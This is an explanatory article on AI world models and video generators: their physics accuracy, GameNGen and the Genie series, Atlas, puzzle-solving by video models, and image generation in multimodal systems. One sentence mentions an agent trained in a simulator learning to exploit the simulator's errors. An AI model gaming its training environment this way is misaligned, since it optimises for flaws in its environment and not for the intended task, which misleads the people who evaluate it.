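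Better-looking video has remained a poor guide to correct physics. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight models, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, on the movement of solid objects. A version of Wan 2.2 produced the frames that looked most like the correct ones, but objects moved most correctly in videos from Seedance 2.0 Fast. In the lamp experiment, too, two models produced better-looking lamps than Wan but placed them less accurately.

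OpenAI's weaker claim, that video generators would become better simulators as developers improved them, has held up. Its stronger suggestion, that scale alone leads to general-purpose simulation, has not been borne out so far, and the experiments with the balls give a specific reason to doubt it. Motamed and colleagues were optimistic that predicting future frames could eventually teach models much more physics, but they left open whether models would also have to interact with the world.

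### How accurate does a simulator need to be?

Defenders of the claim can reply that these tests set a standard people can't meet. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many drew a curved path instead of the correct straight one. Kang and colleagues themselves noted that scientists took centuries to discover Newton's laws, while a child can predict everyday events by combining past experiences. If people have a useful world model without knowing the law of free fall, a video generator might have one too.

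The human ratings that Gao and colleagues collected give this reply some support, because people are evidently not precise judges of motion in a video. People rated how physically correct generated videos were. For the same pair of videos, different people's ratings agreed on which was better, or that the two were equal, only 56.6 percent of the time. The automatic measurements agreed with a human rater almost as often, at 51.6 percent.

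The reply works better for some errors than for others. People might make or overlook a mistake like a ball taking a tenth of a second too long to fall, but not one like a candle appearing from nowhere. They can also recognize when they have no experience of a situation and try it, whereas a video generator depicts unfamiliar events with no more sign of uncertainty than familiar ones.

Approximate simulation can be useful, but how much error is tolerable depends on the use. Engineers and game designers routinely rely on simplified physics, and a director planning a shot of a breaking window does not need every splinter in the right place. Cui and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn when to catch a falling ball, where a small timing error would make the robot miss.

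Unlike a program for calculating the load on a bridge, a video generator has no stated range in which its results hold. The tests show that an average score cannot replace such a range, because the same model can be right about water in connected containers, wrong about two colliding balls, and right about melting ice only if there is no stone in it. An agent that trains inside such a simulator may learn to exploit its errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did.

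## 2024 to 2026: From watching a video to acting in a generated world

Sora produces finished clips, so a viewer cannot change what happens in them. From 2024 on, researchers built generators that respond to a player's keyboard while the video is running. Two Google projects show most clearly what this required. GameNGen imitates the shooting game Doom, and Genie is a series of four models that generate many different worlds.

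### What a video generator lacks

A video generator like Sora receives a caption y and generates all the frames of a clip together:

p(o₁, …, oₙ | y)

In a world that someone can act in, the frames have to come one at a time, because the player has not yet decided what to do next. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, define the task as predicting each frame from all the earlier frames and all the actions so far:

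q(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ)

Here o is a frame and a is an action, such as a key press. The model therefore needs an input for actions and training data that shows what actions do, which captioned videos lack because they do not record actions.

The model also has to be fast, with about 42 milliseconds for each frame at 24 frames per second. Because it works frame by frame, it cannot change a frame the player has already seen, whereas Sora can adjust an early frame to fit a later one.

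The hardest requirement is memory. An ordinary game program stores the state of the whole world, including rooms the player has left, and draws only the visible part. A generator that works from frames alone doesn't store this state. Once the frames that show a place are too old for the model to use, it has to generate the place again without a record of what was there.

Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that Decart and Etched released in late 2024, had too short a memory to keep its world consistent. It generated each frame from the previous one, and a frame of plain blue sky contains almost no information about the landscape below it. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, a new landscape replaced the old one.

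### GameNGen: an image generator retrained on Doom

Valevski and colleagues wanted to know whether a neural network could run a complex game in real time at high quality. They needed far more recorded play than people could easily supply, so they first trained an agent to play Doom. The agent gained 1,000 points for killing an enemy and 500 for finding a secret, lost 5,000 for dying, and earned a bonus for reaching new areas. They wanted varied play that resembled a person's, so they recorded the agent throughout its training, starting with its first random moves. They then trained the neural network, GameNGen, on 70 million examples from these recordings.

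The team also trained a version on random key presses. It did almost as well near the starting position but much worse at medium distances, which random play seldom reaches. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber had expected random play to be enough only for simple tasks.

The generator was built from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an ordinary text-to-image model. Valevski and colleagues replaced its caption input with the player's key presses. They also gave the network the latents of the last 64 frames, alongside the noisy latent of the frame being generated. They then trained it in the same way as an image model. Stable Diffusion's decoder distorted small details such as the numbers in Doom's status bar, so the team retrained the decoder too.

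Stable Diffusion usually takes dozens of steps to remove the noise from a picture. GameNGen needed only four, at 10 milliseconds each on a single Google chip. Decoding took another 10 milliseconds, for a total of 50 milliseconds per frame, or 20 frames per second. Using 64 steps gave no better results. The team believes four steps were enough because Doom's pictures vary little and the previous frames largely determine the next one.

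The amount of training data affected the game's rules more than its appearance. A version trained on 1 million examples drew unfamiliar viewpoints well, but players could not kill monsters in it.

To test the full version, the team showed ten people short clips of GameNGen and the real game side by side and asked which was real. The participants chose correctly 58 percent of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60 percent for 3.2-second clips, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For 3-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of generated play, they were right half the time.

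This is good evidence that the pictures do not deteriorate, but little evidence about whether the game stays consistent. At 20 frames per second, GameNGen's 64 frames of history cover 3.2 seconds, the same length as the longest clips. Raters could not notice that a room had changed since the player's last visit, because no clip was long enough to show both visits. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

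### Why errors build up

GameNGen's history always consisted of real frames from the recordings during training, but during play it consists of the model's own earlier output, which contains small faults. A model trained only on perfect frames has not learned to handle faulty ones, so it generates a slightly worse frame, which then becomes part of the history for the next.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way a model treats existing faults. Suppose that every frame adds one unit of new error and carries over a multiple c of the error in the frame before:

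eₙ = c · eₙ₋₁ + 1

If c is 1.05, each frame increases the existing error by 5 percent, and the total after 100 frames is about 2,610 units. If c is 1, the total is 100. If c is 0.9, the model repairs a tenth of the existing error in each frame, and the total never exceeds 10, however long the game lasts. Drawing each frame more accurately makes the units smaller, but the total stays bounded only if the model also repairs existing error.

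While training GameNGen, the team added random noise to the past frames, in amounts that varied from one example to the next, and gave the network the noise level as an extra input. The network still had to produce a clean next frame, so it learned to correct errors in the past frames instead of copying them. Even when the player stood still, the picture broke down after 20 to 30 frames without this step but stayed clear with it.

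The remedy has a side effect. When Valevski and colleagues edited a frame by hand and started the game from there, GameNGen ignored small changes, as if they were noise, but often kept larger ones. A monster pasted in from a later level would move, shoot at the player and cause damage. A small mark that a player leaves on a wall might disappear for the same reason as the small edits, though the team did not test this.

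Repairing the picture also does not ensure that the game plays out correctly. When GameNGen was given the key presses from a recording of the real game, its output soon diverged from that recording, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. The picture looked just as good, but the player was in a slightly different place.

### Getting by with three seconds of history

GameNGen often keeps track of a game for minutes even though it can use only about three seconds of history. Much of the game's state is visible on the screen. The status bar shows the player's health, ammunition and weapons, and the view usually shows where the player is. The model can also use the health and ammunition to estimate whether the player has already defeated the enemies in an area.

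Such guesses can be wrong. The agent in the recordings usually shot when enemies were present, so GameNGen may produce an enemy if a player keeps firing at nothing. It has learned that shooting and enemies occur together, but not which causes the other. Runway's video generator made a similar mistake when it added a candle for a match to light.

Giving the model more than four frames of history hardly improved its predictions. Valevski and colleagues measured how closely predicted frames matched the real ones using PSNR, a score in decibels where higher is better. The score rose from 20.94 with one frame of history to 22.26 with four, but only to 22.36 with 64. They concluded that longer memory would probably require a different design or training method. One likely reason is that the next frame rarely depends on anything that happened a minute ago, so training on next frames does little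 to teach the model to remember that far back.

### Genie 1: inferring actions from unlabeled video

GameNGen needed an existing game and a record of every key press. Videos on the internet seldom come with such a record. Six months before GameNGen, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, had found a way to do without one. They collected public videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level, and kept about 30,000 hours at 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames per second. The method works as follows:

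1. An encoder receives the frames so far and also the next frame, and describes the change between them with one of eight codes.
2. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reconstruct the next frame.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.
4. A much larger network learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes.
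5. During play, the person chooses the code, and the encoder is no longer needed.

The method works because a choice among eight codes carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The code is therefore most useful when it records what the decoder cannot predict from earlier frames. In a platform game, that is often the player's choice. When a character reaches the edge of a gap, the decoder can easily predict the background of the next frame but not whether the character will jump, so one of the codes comes to mean something like "jump."

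Nobody labels the codes, so a new player has to try them out. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, and they found that each code kept its meaning from one world to another. To measure how much control the codes gave, they had the model regenerate real videos, once with the inferred codes and once with random ones:

control = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred codes) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random codes)

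The difference would be about zero if the codes had no effect, but it was 1.91 decibels on the fourth frame in a version of Genie with 2.5 billion parameters.

They also used the codes to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training data, and trained an agent to imitate the expert. The agent needed only 200 examples with the expert's real actions to learn which action each code stood for. It then did as well as an agent trained on the real actions throughout.

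The method cannot separate the player's choices from other unpredictable events. For example, a code might record an enemy's movement instead of the player's. Eight codes are also too few for a game with many possible actions.

Genie 1 could turn a sketch, a photograph or a picture from a text-to-image model into a scene that a user could control. But it could use only the previous 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and it generated about one frame per second, which was too slow for ordinary play.

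### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

In December 2024, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) presented a version for 3D worlds that people control with a keyboard and mouse. Like GameNGen, it generates latents by diffusion, one frame at a time. It uses classifier-free guidance, the technique that makes image generators follow their captions, to make the world follow the player's actions. The model has to identify what the keys control, so that an arrow key moves the robot and not the trees.

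Genie 2 could redraw some places after they had gone out of view, and its worlds could last up to a minute. But most of the published examples lasted only 10 to 20 seconds and came from the full model. The version that ran in real time had lower picture quality. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reported that Genie 2's worlds often broke down well before a minute. Parker-Holder and colleagues included some failures in their announcement, such as a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player did nothing.

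Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and combined real-time control with much sharper pictures. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model generates 24 frames per second at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Its visual memory extends back as far as one minute, or 1,440 frames, compared with 64 frames for GameNGen. In one example, the trees beside a Greek temple stay the same as they go in and out of view. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character.

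Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency "an emergent capability" because the model has no explicit 3D representation of the world. They give examples in which Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for most of a minute, but they do not report how often it succeeds or explain in technical detail how its memory works.

Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 through a web app (Google, *Project Genie*). Each world could last only 60 seconds, and Google warned that characters might respond late and that the physics might be wrong. In November, Google raised the limit to three minutes, according to *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026).

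Google DeepMind presented Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. At first only selected testers could use it, as Gangwar reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). Subscribers gained access on November 18, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Developers gained access a day later.

Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, describes a model that generates sound along with the picture, so leaves crunch underfoot and characters can speak to the user. While a world is running, the user can type instructions to move the camera, add characters or change the weather. Google's Gemini Omni helps make the world look and behave realistically, while other Gemini models interpret requests, plan events and help keep the simulation coherent.

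Gemini could help with memory, since a language model that follows events might keep a lasting record of them, such as that the player left a lantern burning in the cellar. Google DeepMind does not specify how much of a world Gemini tracks.

Genie 4 has not solved the memory problem. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift. The drift is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated text instructions, and when the user moves around the scene. The model also has trouble with interactions among several independent characters.

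Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 world can last. Google DeepMind's page puts it at "around a minute of continuous interaction." *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The Chinese news article *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (凤凰网 [ifeng], 2026) gives a maximum of 120 seconds for the developer version and adds that, according to Google's documentation, consistency is best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. These figures are compatible if two minutes is the session limit and the quality lasts roughly one minute.

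The comparison with Genie 3 is more doubtful. Genie 4's two minutes is twice the 60 seconds that Project Genie first allowed, but less than the several minutes Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported in 2025 and the three minutes subscribers now get with Genie 3. Genie 4 improved on Genie 3 in sound and realism, but apparently not in duration.

| System | Picture | Frames per second | Duration | Usable history |
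|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1, February 2024 | Trained on 160 × 90 video | About 1 | Not stated | 16 frames |
| GameNGen, August 2024 | 320 × 240 | 20 | Many minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Genie 2, December 2024 | 360p | Real time only at lower quality | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | Some places out of view, length not stated |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | 720p | 24 | Several minutes, at first 60 seconds for subscribers | Up to 1 minute |
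| Genie 4, October 2026 | 720p | 24 | About 1 minute according to Google DeepMind, up to 2 according to gen-ai.news | Not stated |

GameNGen's long duration can't be compared with the others', because it generates a single game whose levels it was trained on. When earlier frames drop out of its history, it can still recognize a corridor and draw what usually comes next. Genie generates a world that did not exist before the user asked for it, so it has to stay consistent without training data that shows what is around the corner.

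### Storing the shape: Marble and Atlas

World Labs takes a different approach to memory. On September 1, 2026, it introduced a model that will power future versions of Marble, its tool for creating 3D worlds. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can generate up to a minute of video at 1440p, with four times as many pixels per frame as Genie 4. It can also output explicit 3D geometry, a stored description of where the surfaces in a scene are.

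Atlas assigns each picture it works with to a position in space. In one example, World Labs gave it a single ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas drew the garden accurately and invented the surroundings. When given a second photograph, it also drew the cottage next door accurately, and a third photograph allowed it to add the main house and get the whole scene right. World Labs says a scene stays the same however often the user changes the camera's path.

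Storing a scene's 3D shape largely solves the memory problem. A program draws every view from the same data, as DreamFusion did with its NeRFs, so a tower cannot appear while the player is looking the other way. The scene lasts as long as the file, and the program can draw it without running a large network for every frame. Designers can also measure the scene, edit it and combine it with other 3D models.

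The disadvantage is that a shape does not move or react by itself. Valevski and colleagues noted that NeRFs and similar methods are often limited to static scenes. Someone has to add movement and rules, in code or with another model, for a stored river to flow or a stored door to open. Genie generates the river's movement the same way it generates the banks, and the user can make it rain by typing a sentence. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that worlds made frame by frame are "far more dynamic and rich" for this reason.

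Atlas' video mode lies between the two approaches. It generates pictures, as Genie does, but each one has a known position, so when the camera returns to a place, the model should be able to use earlier views of it and not just the most recent frames. However, the long videos that World Labs published follow preset camera paths. Moving the camera is also a limited kind of action, since it changes only what the viewer sees.

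### How much of this came from DALL-E?

GameNGen is the most direct evidence that playable worlds descend from text-to-image models, because it started as one. Google's Genie systems have a looser link to such models. The worlds in the Genie 2 announcement began with pictures from Google's text-to-image model Imagen 3. In a post quoted by TechSpot, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Project Genie as a combination of Genie 3, Gemini and the image generator Nano Banana Pro. With these systems, a person can describe a scene, get a picture of it and then explore it, which is close to what DALL-E's admirers had hoped for.

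But GameNGen kept Stable Diffusion's ability to draw while removing the link between captions and pictures, which was the main achievement of DALL-E and its competitors. It is unclear how much that ability helped, because the experiments varied the history, the noise and the training data but did not compare GameNGen with the same network trained from scratch. The version that drew well after 1 million examples but could not kill monsters fits the idea that the image model supplied the appearance and the recordings supplied the rules, but appearance may just be easier to learn.

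The ability to respond to actions came from older research. Bruce and colleagues cite models from 2015 and 2017 that predicted the next frame of a game from the player's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment followed in 2018, and GameGAN imitated the same game in 2020. In January 2021, the month of DALL-E's announcement, *Playable Video Generation* described how to control videos with actions inferred from unlabeled footage. Genie 1 develops that idea, and Bruce and colleagues present it in their 2024 paper as a generalization of the earlier work.

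Each of these earlier systems covered only a single game or narrow setting. Genie's main advance was to generate many different worlds on request. The example of image generators probably mattered most here, because they had shown that one large model trained on varied internet data could produce pictures of almost anything. Genie 1 was trained in a similar way on videos of games, though without captions. Like the first DALL-E, it turned images into tokens, but it did so with VQ-VAE, the DeepMind technique that DALL-E's own method drew heavily on.

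Some of the same people worked on both kinds of system. Scott Reed, who led the 2016 work on drawing birds from captions, co-wrote the Genie 1 paper. So did Jeff Clune, who predicted in 2016 that people would soon be able to get a picture of anything they described. Ben Poole, who worked on DreamFusion, was a core contributor to Genie 4. None of the three co-wrote the DALL-E papers. The history better supports the claim that generated worlds descend from text-to-image research in general, together with research on learned games, than that they descend from DALL-E in particular.

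### Why not program the world instead?

Despite this progress, a critic could ask why anyone would use a neural network in place of a game engine. If a player with 50 bullets fires one, an engine applies a written rule and stores 49. GameNGen has to read the 50 from its own picture and draw a 49 in the next, and it can get either step wrong. A coded game can also save its state, so the player can return to the same castle the next day. According to 凤凰网, users cannot resume a Genie 4 session once it has ended.

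How much inconsistencies and delays matter depends on the use. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a generated castle, comes back and finds an extra tower. A filmmaker testing camera angles could probably accept that, but the designer of a lasting game world could not. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, or 5 to 12 frames at 24 frames per second. That delay is acceptable for walking through a garden but not for dodging fireballs.

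Generated worlds have an advantage over game engines, which can show only what someone has built and programmed. One of the example prompts for Genie 4 asks for a stream of pink satin that winds through a meadow and ripples in the wind. With an engine, someone would have to model the cloth and set up the wind. Valevski and colleagues hope that people will eventually develop games by describing them or supplying example pictures, which could make the work cheaper and open to more people. Their own system, GameNGen, does not do this. Its training data came from a finished game, and they acknowledge that it cannot easily produce new ones.

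Price is another obstacle. When Genie 3 appeared, TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) questioned whether such expensive models would have valuable uses soon. 凤凰网 puts the price of Genie 4 for developers at about $6.05 a minute, so an hour would cost about $363, and it would take at least 30 separate sessions. That is far from the zero marginal cost that Thompson's forecast assumed. An extra hour of a finished conventional game, run on the player's own computer, costs almost nothing.

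Generated worlds also compete with a newer approach, in which a language model writes the code for a game. Bruce and colleagues already cited language models that wrote code for game levels. This approach would make a world easy to create while keeping the reliability of a game engine, and language models have become much better at programming since 2024. GPT-6 Astra's results on GenOlympiad also suggest that code works better for placing objects accurately. However, a coded world still needs detailed models of its people, plants and fabrics before it can look like film footage, whereas Genie generates all of these from a sentence or a photograph.

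## 2025 and 2026: Solving visual problems by generating images and video

In 2021, DALL-E solved some of Raven's progressive matrices by drawing the missing piece, without any training for such puzzles. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried the same idea on a much larger scale with the video generator Veo 3. They gave it a picture of a problem and asked for a video showing the solution.

### What Veo 3 could do without training

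For *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 18,384 videos. For each eight-second video, they gave Veo 3 an image to use as the first frame and a written instruction. They tried 62 tasks with 12 videos each and judged for themselves whether each video solved the task.

The results varied widely by task. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos, but only one video showed numbered bubbles popping in the right order. When asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, it generated a suitable tool in 11 of 12 videos, but in 10 of those 11, something passed through the glass.

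Some tasks resembled simple Raven's puzzles. Veo 3 correctly continued a row of arrows in all 12 videos, growing squares in 10, shrinking circles in 9 and a pattern of dots in 4. It failed on a harder puzzle of the same type. DALL-E had also managed the simple patterns and failed the hard ones, but the puzzles differed too much to measure the progress from DALL-E to Veo 3.

The team tested seven tasks more strictly and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier.

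| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes of 5 by 5 cells | 78% solved within ten attempts | Veo 2: 14% |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | Right number in up to 93%, within ten attempts | Veo 2: about the same as guessing |
| Segmentation (covering each object with a flat color) | Overlap of 0.74 out of 1, best of ten | Google's image editor Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Tracing edges | 0.77 out of 1, best of ten | Best specialized system: 0.90 |
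| Completing a symmetrical pattern | 48% for familiar shapes and 68% for random patterns, one attempt with the best prompt | Veo 2 and Nano Banana: far behind |

Three people rated Veo 3's edits to 30 pictures, such as turning a fire hydrant red. The model preserved details and textures well but sometimes also moved the camera or animated the people. The seventh task was visual analogies. The model could copy a change of color or size but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations, usually turning the object around the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered the score further because the errors were consistent.

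### One maze, frame by frame

Language models often solve problems better when they write out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that the frames of a video can work similarly, as a "chain-of-frames."

Suppose a red circle starts in the top left corner of a maze and has to reach a green circle in the bottom right. The corridor runs to the right and then forks. One branch leads down to a dead end, and the other continues right and then down to the goal. The video could solve the maze like this:

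1. The circle slides right until it reaches the fork. Its position in each frame records how far it has come.
2. It passes the dead end and continues right.
3. It turns down at the corner and stops on the green circle.

Eight seconds of video contain 192 frames. On a 12-cell route, the circle has 16 frames to cross each cell, so each frame needs only a tiny change from the one before. A program checked Veo's videos for illegal moves, such as crossing a wall or shifting the goal. A video failed if the circle cut through one corner, even if it ended in the right place.

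The fork is harder than the rest of the route because only the layout further on shows which branch leads to the goal. A model that generated its frames strictly in order would have to look ahead or back out of a dead end. But most current video generators, like Sora, work on the whole clip at once. *Memento* (2026) notes that no frame is finished before the others.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes the idea of a chain of frames, finding instead that solutions develop over the steps of noise removal. Early on, a clip often contains several possible routes, and the model mostly settles on one during the middle steps. In the example, a faint circle might appear in both branches of the fork until one fades away.

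If this is right, a longer maze needs more frames but does not automatically get more steps of computation, and the model has little chance to recover from a bad start. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that later steps mainly refine an early guess and seldom correct it. *Memento* generates the video in separate passes to try to build a real chain of steps. Each pass handles one step of the problem and provides its boundary frame to the next.

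Video was not always necessary, either. Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed all the irregular ones. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes written in text characters, but it fell behind on 9-by-9 mazes and generally struggled when given the maze as a picture.

### Ten attempts and a rewritten prompt

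Several of the best results count a problem as solved if any of ten videos is right, a rule as lenient as the one in Scott Alexander's bet. The pictures in the animal task showed one to nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine. The chance of at least one correct guess in ten is

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

Veo 3's 93 percent is therefore better than guessing, but by less than it seems. Similarly, a model with a 14 percent chance of solving a given maze on each attempt would solve about 78 percent of mazes within ten attempts.

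Ten attempts are still useful for mazes, because a program can check each route and keep a correct one. For segmentation, however, the score of 0.74 comes from the best of 1,920 frames across ten videos, and finding that frame requires comparing frames with the correct answer. Wiedemer and colleagues also scored the last frame, but Veo tends to keep changing a scene after it has finished the task. They found that adding something harmless for it to animate, such as a spinning color wheel, helped keep the rest of the scene still.

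"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" argues that its results are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a different prompt might work better. Veo 3's success rate in completing random symmetrical patterns ranged from 4 to 68 percent across ten wordings of the same request. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a user who does not know the best wording may get much worse results than the published ones.

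Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledged that this model probably solved some of the tasks, including a small Sudoku that was solved correctly in two thirds of the videos. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures for the mazes, the symmetry task and a robot navigation task, and it could not reliably solve them. Veo 3 therefore probably solved those three itself, but they did not check most of the 62 tasks this way.

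Specialized systems remained better at many of the tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was also weaker than specialized language systems in 2020, but general models later replaced most of those systems. They expected the same to happen in computer vision once video models became cheap and reliable enough.

### Have video models become reliable?

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), an early follow-up, found Veo 3 promising on short tasks that depend on what is visible nearby, but weak on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. It concluded that such models were "not yet reliable" on their own.

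In February 2026, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* introduced a test of 100 tasks, scored automatically by fixed rules. In one task, a dot has to pick up a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same color. People scored 0.974 out of 1, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480.

The project also trained the open model Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 examples of such problems. The model's overall score rose from 0.371 to 0.685, and its score on types of task not in the training data rose from 0.329 to 0.610. This is good evidence that the skill can transfer. But the last 200,000 examples raised the overall score by only 0.003, so more of the same data is unlikely to close the gap with people.

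These tasks use simple drawings, which might put models trained on ordinary footage at a disadvantage. For their 27 tasks, He and colleagues used realistic pictures and found that models broke down less often on them than on abstract versions. They graded each video by multiplying a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules. A video in which nothing moves therefore scores zero even though it breaks no rules, and a video that reaches the goal by breaking rules loses points.

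ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, at 51.0 out of 100, ahead of Sora 2 at 36.7 and Veo 3.1 at 32.0. He and colleagues kept only tasks that, in a trial, at least one model solved and at least one failed, so the 51.0 does not estimate how well Seedance solves visual problems in general.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for many attempts. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a video model on mazes and two other kinds of puzzle, using rewards that a program can check. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) aims to make a single video as good as possible, and describes an error in the model it started from. When the model had to mark an object that was not in the picture, it added one or recolored another object to match, then marked that. Unlike a text model, a video generator can change the picture it is given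 to fit its answer.

In November 2026, part of the Veo 3 team published a sequel, *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al., 2026). It tested whether newer models improve when the prompt includes solved examples, as GPT-3 did with text. The tests used Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 without further training.

One of their tasks is a recoloring rule that they invented so that it would be unfamiliar to the models. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the new values are

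r′ = 255 − b, g′ = g, b′ = (r + 128) mod 256

A pixel with values 200, 50 and 30 becomes 225, 50 and 72. The prompt explained the rule in words, but without examples Omni did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. The team tried 32 prompt layouts for still images. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of them, and using four examples reduced it further in 28.

This does not necessarily mean that Omni had worked out the rule. An example showing only the finished picture helped almost as much as one that also included the original. The finished picture alone cannot show how the colors changed, so much of the benefit probably came from showing what kind of result the team wanted. The continued gains from further examples are better evidence of learning, though Hochlehnert and colleagues note that this evidence is not conclusive.

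Examples also helped with marking the direction each surface faces, which Veo 3 had failed to do in 2025. The gains on reasoning problems were smaller and less consistent. Omni needed five examples to do significantly better on mazes, and both models sometimes got worse with more examples because they mixed elements from different ones. Specialized models were still ahead. DALL-E's unplanned skill has therefore become broad, but in late 2026 it is not yet dependable enough to replace specialized models.

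### Image generation moves into general models

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, its general model for text, images and sound. This was a move back toward the first DALL-E, which handled text and image tokens as a single sequence. OpenAI described the new generator as autoregressive, unlike the diffusion models it replaced, but did not publish the full design. A month later, OpenAI offered the technology to developers as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

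OpenAI has disclosed less about the later versions. 9to5Mac reported that Images 2.0 introduced a choice between "Instant" and "Thinking" levels, which suggests that the system can do some reasoning before it generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists broad sources of training data but does not describe the architecture.

The card does describe an unusual safety test. To check whether Images 2.5 had dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, OpenAI gave it questions written for language models and had it draw a picture containing its written reasoning and answer. OpenAI graded the answers and found that the model stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high risk. The first DALL-E could not have taken this test because it had trouble drawing even a short piece of text.

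Gemini Omni accepts text, pictures and video in the same prompt, and can generate, edit or extend video. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the finished product, so their experiments show what it can do with mixed input but not how Google combined the parts.

Reka, an AI company, has been more open about its design. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) presents a 19-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, video and robot actions in a single context, so each output can draw on everything earlier in the conversation. In Reka's demonstration, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, then a box around the lighthouse, a video of a drone approaching it, and the same video in a snowstorm. The user then asks what changed between the two videos. Rho-1 answers correctly, although the reasoning it wrote beforehand wrongly mentions falling snow in the sunny video.

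Rho-1 is only a partial return to the first DALL-E. It predicts text one token at a time but generates pictures and video by diffusion, in eight passes. Researchers had combined the two methods before, as in the 2024 paper *Transfusion: Predict the Next Token and Diffuse Images with One Multi-Modal Model*, which is listed in the *‘DALL·E 1’ directory* on Gwern's website. Like the 2021 model, Rho-1 uses a shared context, so it can refer to every word of a request while it draws. The newer models can also draw a picture and then use that context to answer questions about it.

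### Does drawing help a model reason?

A student who is stuck on a geometry problem may draw an extra line and see the answer. If AI models could do the same, image generation would be useful even to people who never want a picture. To test whether they can, researchers have to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of planning it, since a language model may benefit only from deciding what to draw.

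*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,200 problems that are hard to solve from a written description of the image. The models answered under four conditions: reasoning in text only, planning changes to the picture without seeing them carried out, seeing the changed picture, and seeing a plausible but wrong version of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

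| Model | Text only | Planned changes | Changed picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only OpenAI's o3 did better when it saw the changed picture than with planning alone, and it solved just three more of the 1,200 problems than it did by reasoning in text. Every model scored lower with wrong pictures than with right ones, so the pictures did affect their answers. GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on geometry with text but 46 percent with drawings, although one might expect drawing to help most there.

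Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used image generators to make the helper pictures in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* A vision-language model, which reads images and text but answers in text, first wrote a hint describing a useful picture. A generator drew it, and the model then answered using both the original and the new picture. Across 13 pairs of models and ten tasks, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, with the largest drop for Gemini 3.0 Flash, the strongest vision-language model.

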